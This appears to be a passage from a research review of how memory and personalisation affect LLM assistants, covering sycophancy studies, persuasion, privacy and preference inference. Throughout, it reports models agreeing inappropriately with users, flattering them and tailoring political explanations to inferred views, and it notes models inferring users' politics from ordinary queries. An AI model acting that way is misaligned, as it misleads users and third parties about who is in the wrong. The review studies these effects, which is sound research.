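Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten, so a response counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint at this.

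| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |

These increases may not be due to what the models knew about the students. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which could encourage agreement. Unrelated synthetic conversations that contained nothing about any user also raised sycophancy, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

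Memory systems that extract facts from conversations may add to the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three such systems with plain chat history across five models and finds more sycophancy with the memory systems. One remedy it proposes is to store the assistant's side of the conversation too. Presumably this helps because the memory then contains the assistant's corrections as well as the user's claims.

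The content of a profile does matter in a larger test from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement, each tailored to one of 953 invented users. Putting that user's profile directly before the message made 14 models agree inappropriately 7 percentage points more often. Using another user's profile instead, a control that the user studies in the last section lacked, made little difference. This shows that the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

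All 14 models became more sycophantic with the matching profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. Real profiles are often less complete than these invented ones, so we can't infer from these results how often the problem occurs in everyday use. But these results and GPT 5.1's results with the students' profiles suggest that developers can largely avoid it.

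Tone is harder to separate from agreement than Gârbacea's scheme suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. They then trained a small model on each set of criteria and another on its opposite. The model trained on the supportiveness criteria agreed inappropriately 6 points more often than the model trained on their opposite, and the average difference across all 20 qualities was 3 points.

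They had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen qualities produced differences in both directions. Still, a user who asks only for a supportive tone could also get unwarranted agreement if the developer's criteria don't distinguish between the two.

### What people choose and what they would endorse

In PRISM-X, people didn't reliably choose honest criticism over flattery, so personalised training may not reduce sycophancy. A language model scored the responses for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100. An extra point for specific, concrete content was associated with about twice that increase, 4.9 points.

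The two models trained on PRISM ratings were half a point more sycophantic than the untrained ones. If these associations are causal, sycophancy added only about one point to their ratings, so it doesn't explain most of their advantage. One of the two learned only from pooled ratings, so training on human preferences can increase sycophancy even when the model doesn't adapt to individuals.

In other human data, the preference for agreement is weaker and varies with the setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed three collections of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable response in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, and in the rest the two were equally agreeable. In Community Alignment, the figures were 16% and 14%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user's claim was true and agreement was therefore appropriate.

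When the user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers suggest that Arena voters pick what they personally like, whereas Community Alignment encourages annotators to think about values. The two groups also saw different conversations, so the difference may not be due only to how much they reflected.

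Kirk and colleagues are careful not to assume that a personalised response is one the user would endorse as being in their best interest. The earlier squared-loss model can show when this matters. Let $\theta_u$ be the response that user $u$ would endorse on reflection, and let $\theta_u + d_u$ be the one their choices point to. The difference $d_u$ could come from a liking for flattery, for example. If we measure losses from what people would endorse, and the system reads their choices perfectly, the average losses are:

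$$\text{same response for everyone: } \mathrm{Var}(\theta_u) + \bar{d}^{\,2} \qquad\qquad \text{personalised: } \mathrm{Var}(d_u) + \bar{d}^{\,2}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d_u$, and the shared response is the average of people's choices. Personalisation helps only if people's considered preferences vary more than the differences between those preferences and their choices do. That is plausible for length or technical vocabulary. It is much less plausible for agreement with a false claim, because almost everyone would want to know that they were wrong, so $\mathrm{Var}(\theta_u)$ is close to zero. In that case, a personalised assistant would give the most flattery to the people who like it most.

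Models already do something like this without a profile. In the Meta tests, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement, and with 14% when the user welcomed it.

Giving everyone the same response doesn't remove $\bar{d}^{\,2}$, the part of the loss that comes from a weakness people share. Training on pooled clicks could make GPT‑4o flatter everyone because a liking for flattery is one such weakness. To reduce this term, a developer needs evidence other than quick choices, such as people's later judgments of whether a response served them well.

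Some people might think it over and still want an assistant that always takes their side. Gârbacea's argument from autonomy supports giving them one where nobody else is affected. But the Reddit conflicts all involved another person, who could be worse off if the assistant told the user that they had done nothing wrong. Kirk and colleagues note that John Stuart Mill's harm principle would permit personalisation only if it harms nobody else, while other philosophers would ask whether it also serves the community.

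### Congenial views and persuasion

An assistant can also adopt a user's outlook without agreeing with anything they have said. Jain and colleagues had two models suggest and explain a US government policy on each of ten issues, such as immigration and taxes. Students rated how closely two responses reflected their own politics, one written with their past conversations in the prompt and one written without those conversations.

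Past conversations made no significant difference overall, but the responses moved closer to the student's views when the model could infer them. Students whose politics the model had described very accurately rated its responses a quarter to half a point higher, on a four-point scale, than students whose politics it couldn't infer. Better profiles may therefore produce explanations closer to the user's views, even when the user hasn't asked for them. The study didn't test whether this changed or hardened anyone's opinions.

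Gârbacea accepts that personalised assistants could trap people in filter bubbles, but argues that shared models narrow opinion in another way, citing a study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which prolonged use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea proposes satisfying each user's preferences as far as possible while requiring a minimum diversity of viewpoints. People may also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to hear from more than their own side, and a system could learn those too. A developer would still have to decide which views count towards diversity, and that value judgement would be the same for every user.

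The same knowledge of a user could help someone else persuade them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, whose method selects the values relevant to each request, acknowledge that their system could be used this way and say that no change to the method can prevent it. Gârbacea replies that shared models also influence people, by imposing one set of norms, and that the answer is transparency and user control. This only partly answers the objection, because a shared model can't pick the argument that works best on a particular person.

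How much personalisation adds to persuasion is uncertain. Akbulut and colleagues review one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential, and another in which personalising political arguments mattered little compared with the choice of model, training and rhetorical strategy. In their own five-day trial, personalising the chatbot didn't make people feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions did accept slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

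### Personal data and stereotypes

Personalisation needs information that a generic response doesn't. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system consults a person's value profile each time it answers, so somebody has to store and protect that profile.

Asking people to share less is only a partial solution, because models can infer what users haven't disclosed. Jain and colleagues tested this with two weeks of students' ordinary queries. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. The students could delete any exchange they didn't want to share, but they removed only 14 in total. Deleting sensitive messages wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a model can still infer someone's politics from the remaining ones.

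Memory may also encourage people to reveal more. Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, and the number rose faster over the five days when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The average was 3.3 per session with memory and 3.0 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People in the memory group didn't report disclosing more or regretting it more, so they may not have noticed.

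When a system has little data about someone, it can fall back on their age, gender or nationality. Kirk and colleagues object that this puts people into categories without their consent and treats a fluid identity as fixed. Gârbacea, by contrast, expects personalisation to help people whose needs differ from the dominant group's. Both could be right, because a system that learns from what someone asks for can rely less on assumptions about their group.

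Guessing people's preferences from their demographics also seems to work badly. In PRISM-X, responses to prompts containing only demographic details such as age, gender and employment were rated 52 out of 100 on average. Adding a summary of the person's past preferences raised this to 59, and the model with a learned vector for each person scored 65. Response length may explain part of these gaps. But demographics predicted preferences only weakly in the earlier studies, so a developer who relies on them risks offending people for very little benefit.

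### Settings or silent inference?

Users can state their preferences, or a system can infer them. ChatGPT supports both. Its custom instructions let users write down how they want it to respond, and its memory retains details from past conversations.

PRISM-X participants preferred an assistant to ask what they want rather than infer it. They rated six ways of personalising an assistant for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would have. Methods that used people's stated preferences or their ratings of responses averaged 74 out of 100, while those that used passive inference averaged 53. Learning from chat history scored in between because people thought it useful but felt it gave them less control. Inference from psychological traits or physical reactions was the least popular.

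Silent inference can also misread what people like. Kirk and colleagues compared the model each participant said was best with the one they spoke to first or wrote to most. The two matched only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among four models. An assistant that learned only from which model people spoke to first or most would often learn the wrong preference.

Settings are probably closer to what people would endorse on reflection, because people write them without a flattering answer in front of them. Most PRISM participants still agreed with their own written instructions two years later. The T-POP experiments suggested that settings are also efficient when a preference is easy to name.

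But adjusting settings takes effort, and Kirk and colleagues point out that this effort may fall mostly on minorities, whose needs differ most from the defaults. People also can't set a preference they don't know they have. Models often apply a stated preference where it doesn't belong, as in the messages to tax agents and landlords.

An assistant could propose a preference it has inferred and wait for the user to accept it. Gârbacea recommends that users should be able to view, correct and delete whatever a system has learned about them, and that their explicit choices should override its inferences. This is straightforward with a written profile but much harder with a learned vector, which was the more successful form of personalisation in PRISM-X. People had deliberately given the ratings used to learn that vector, but they couldn't read it to check what the model had learned about them.
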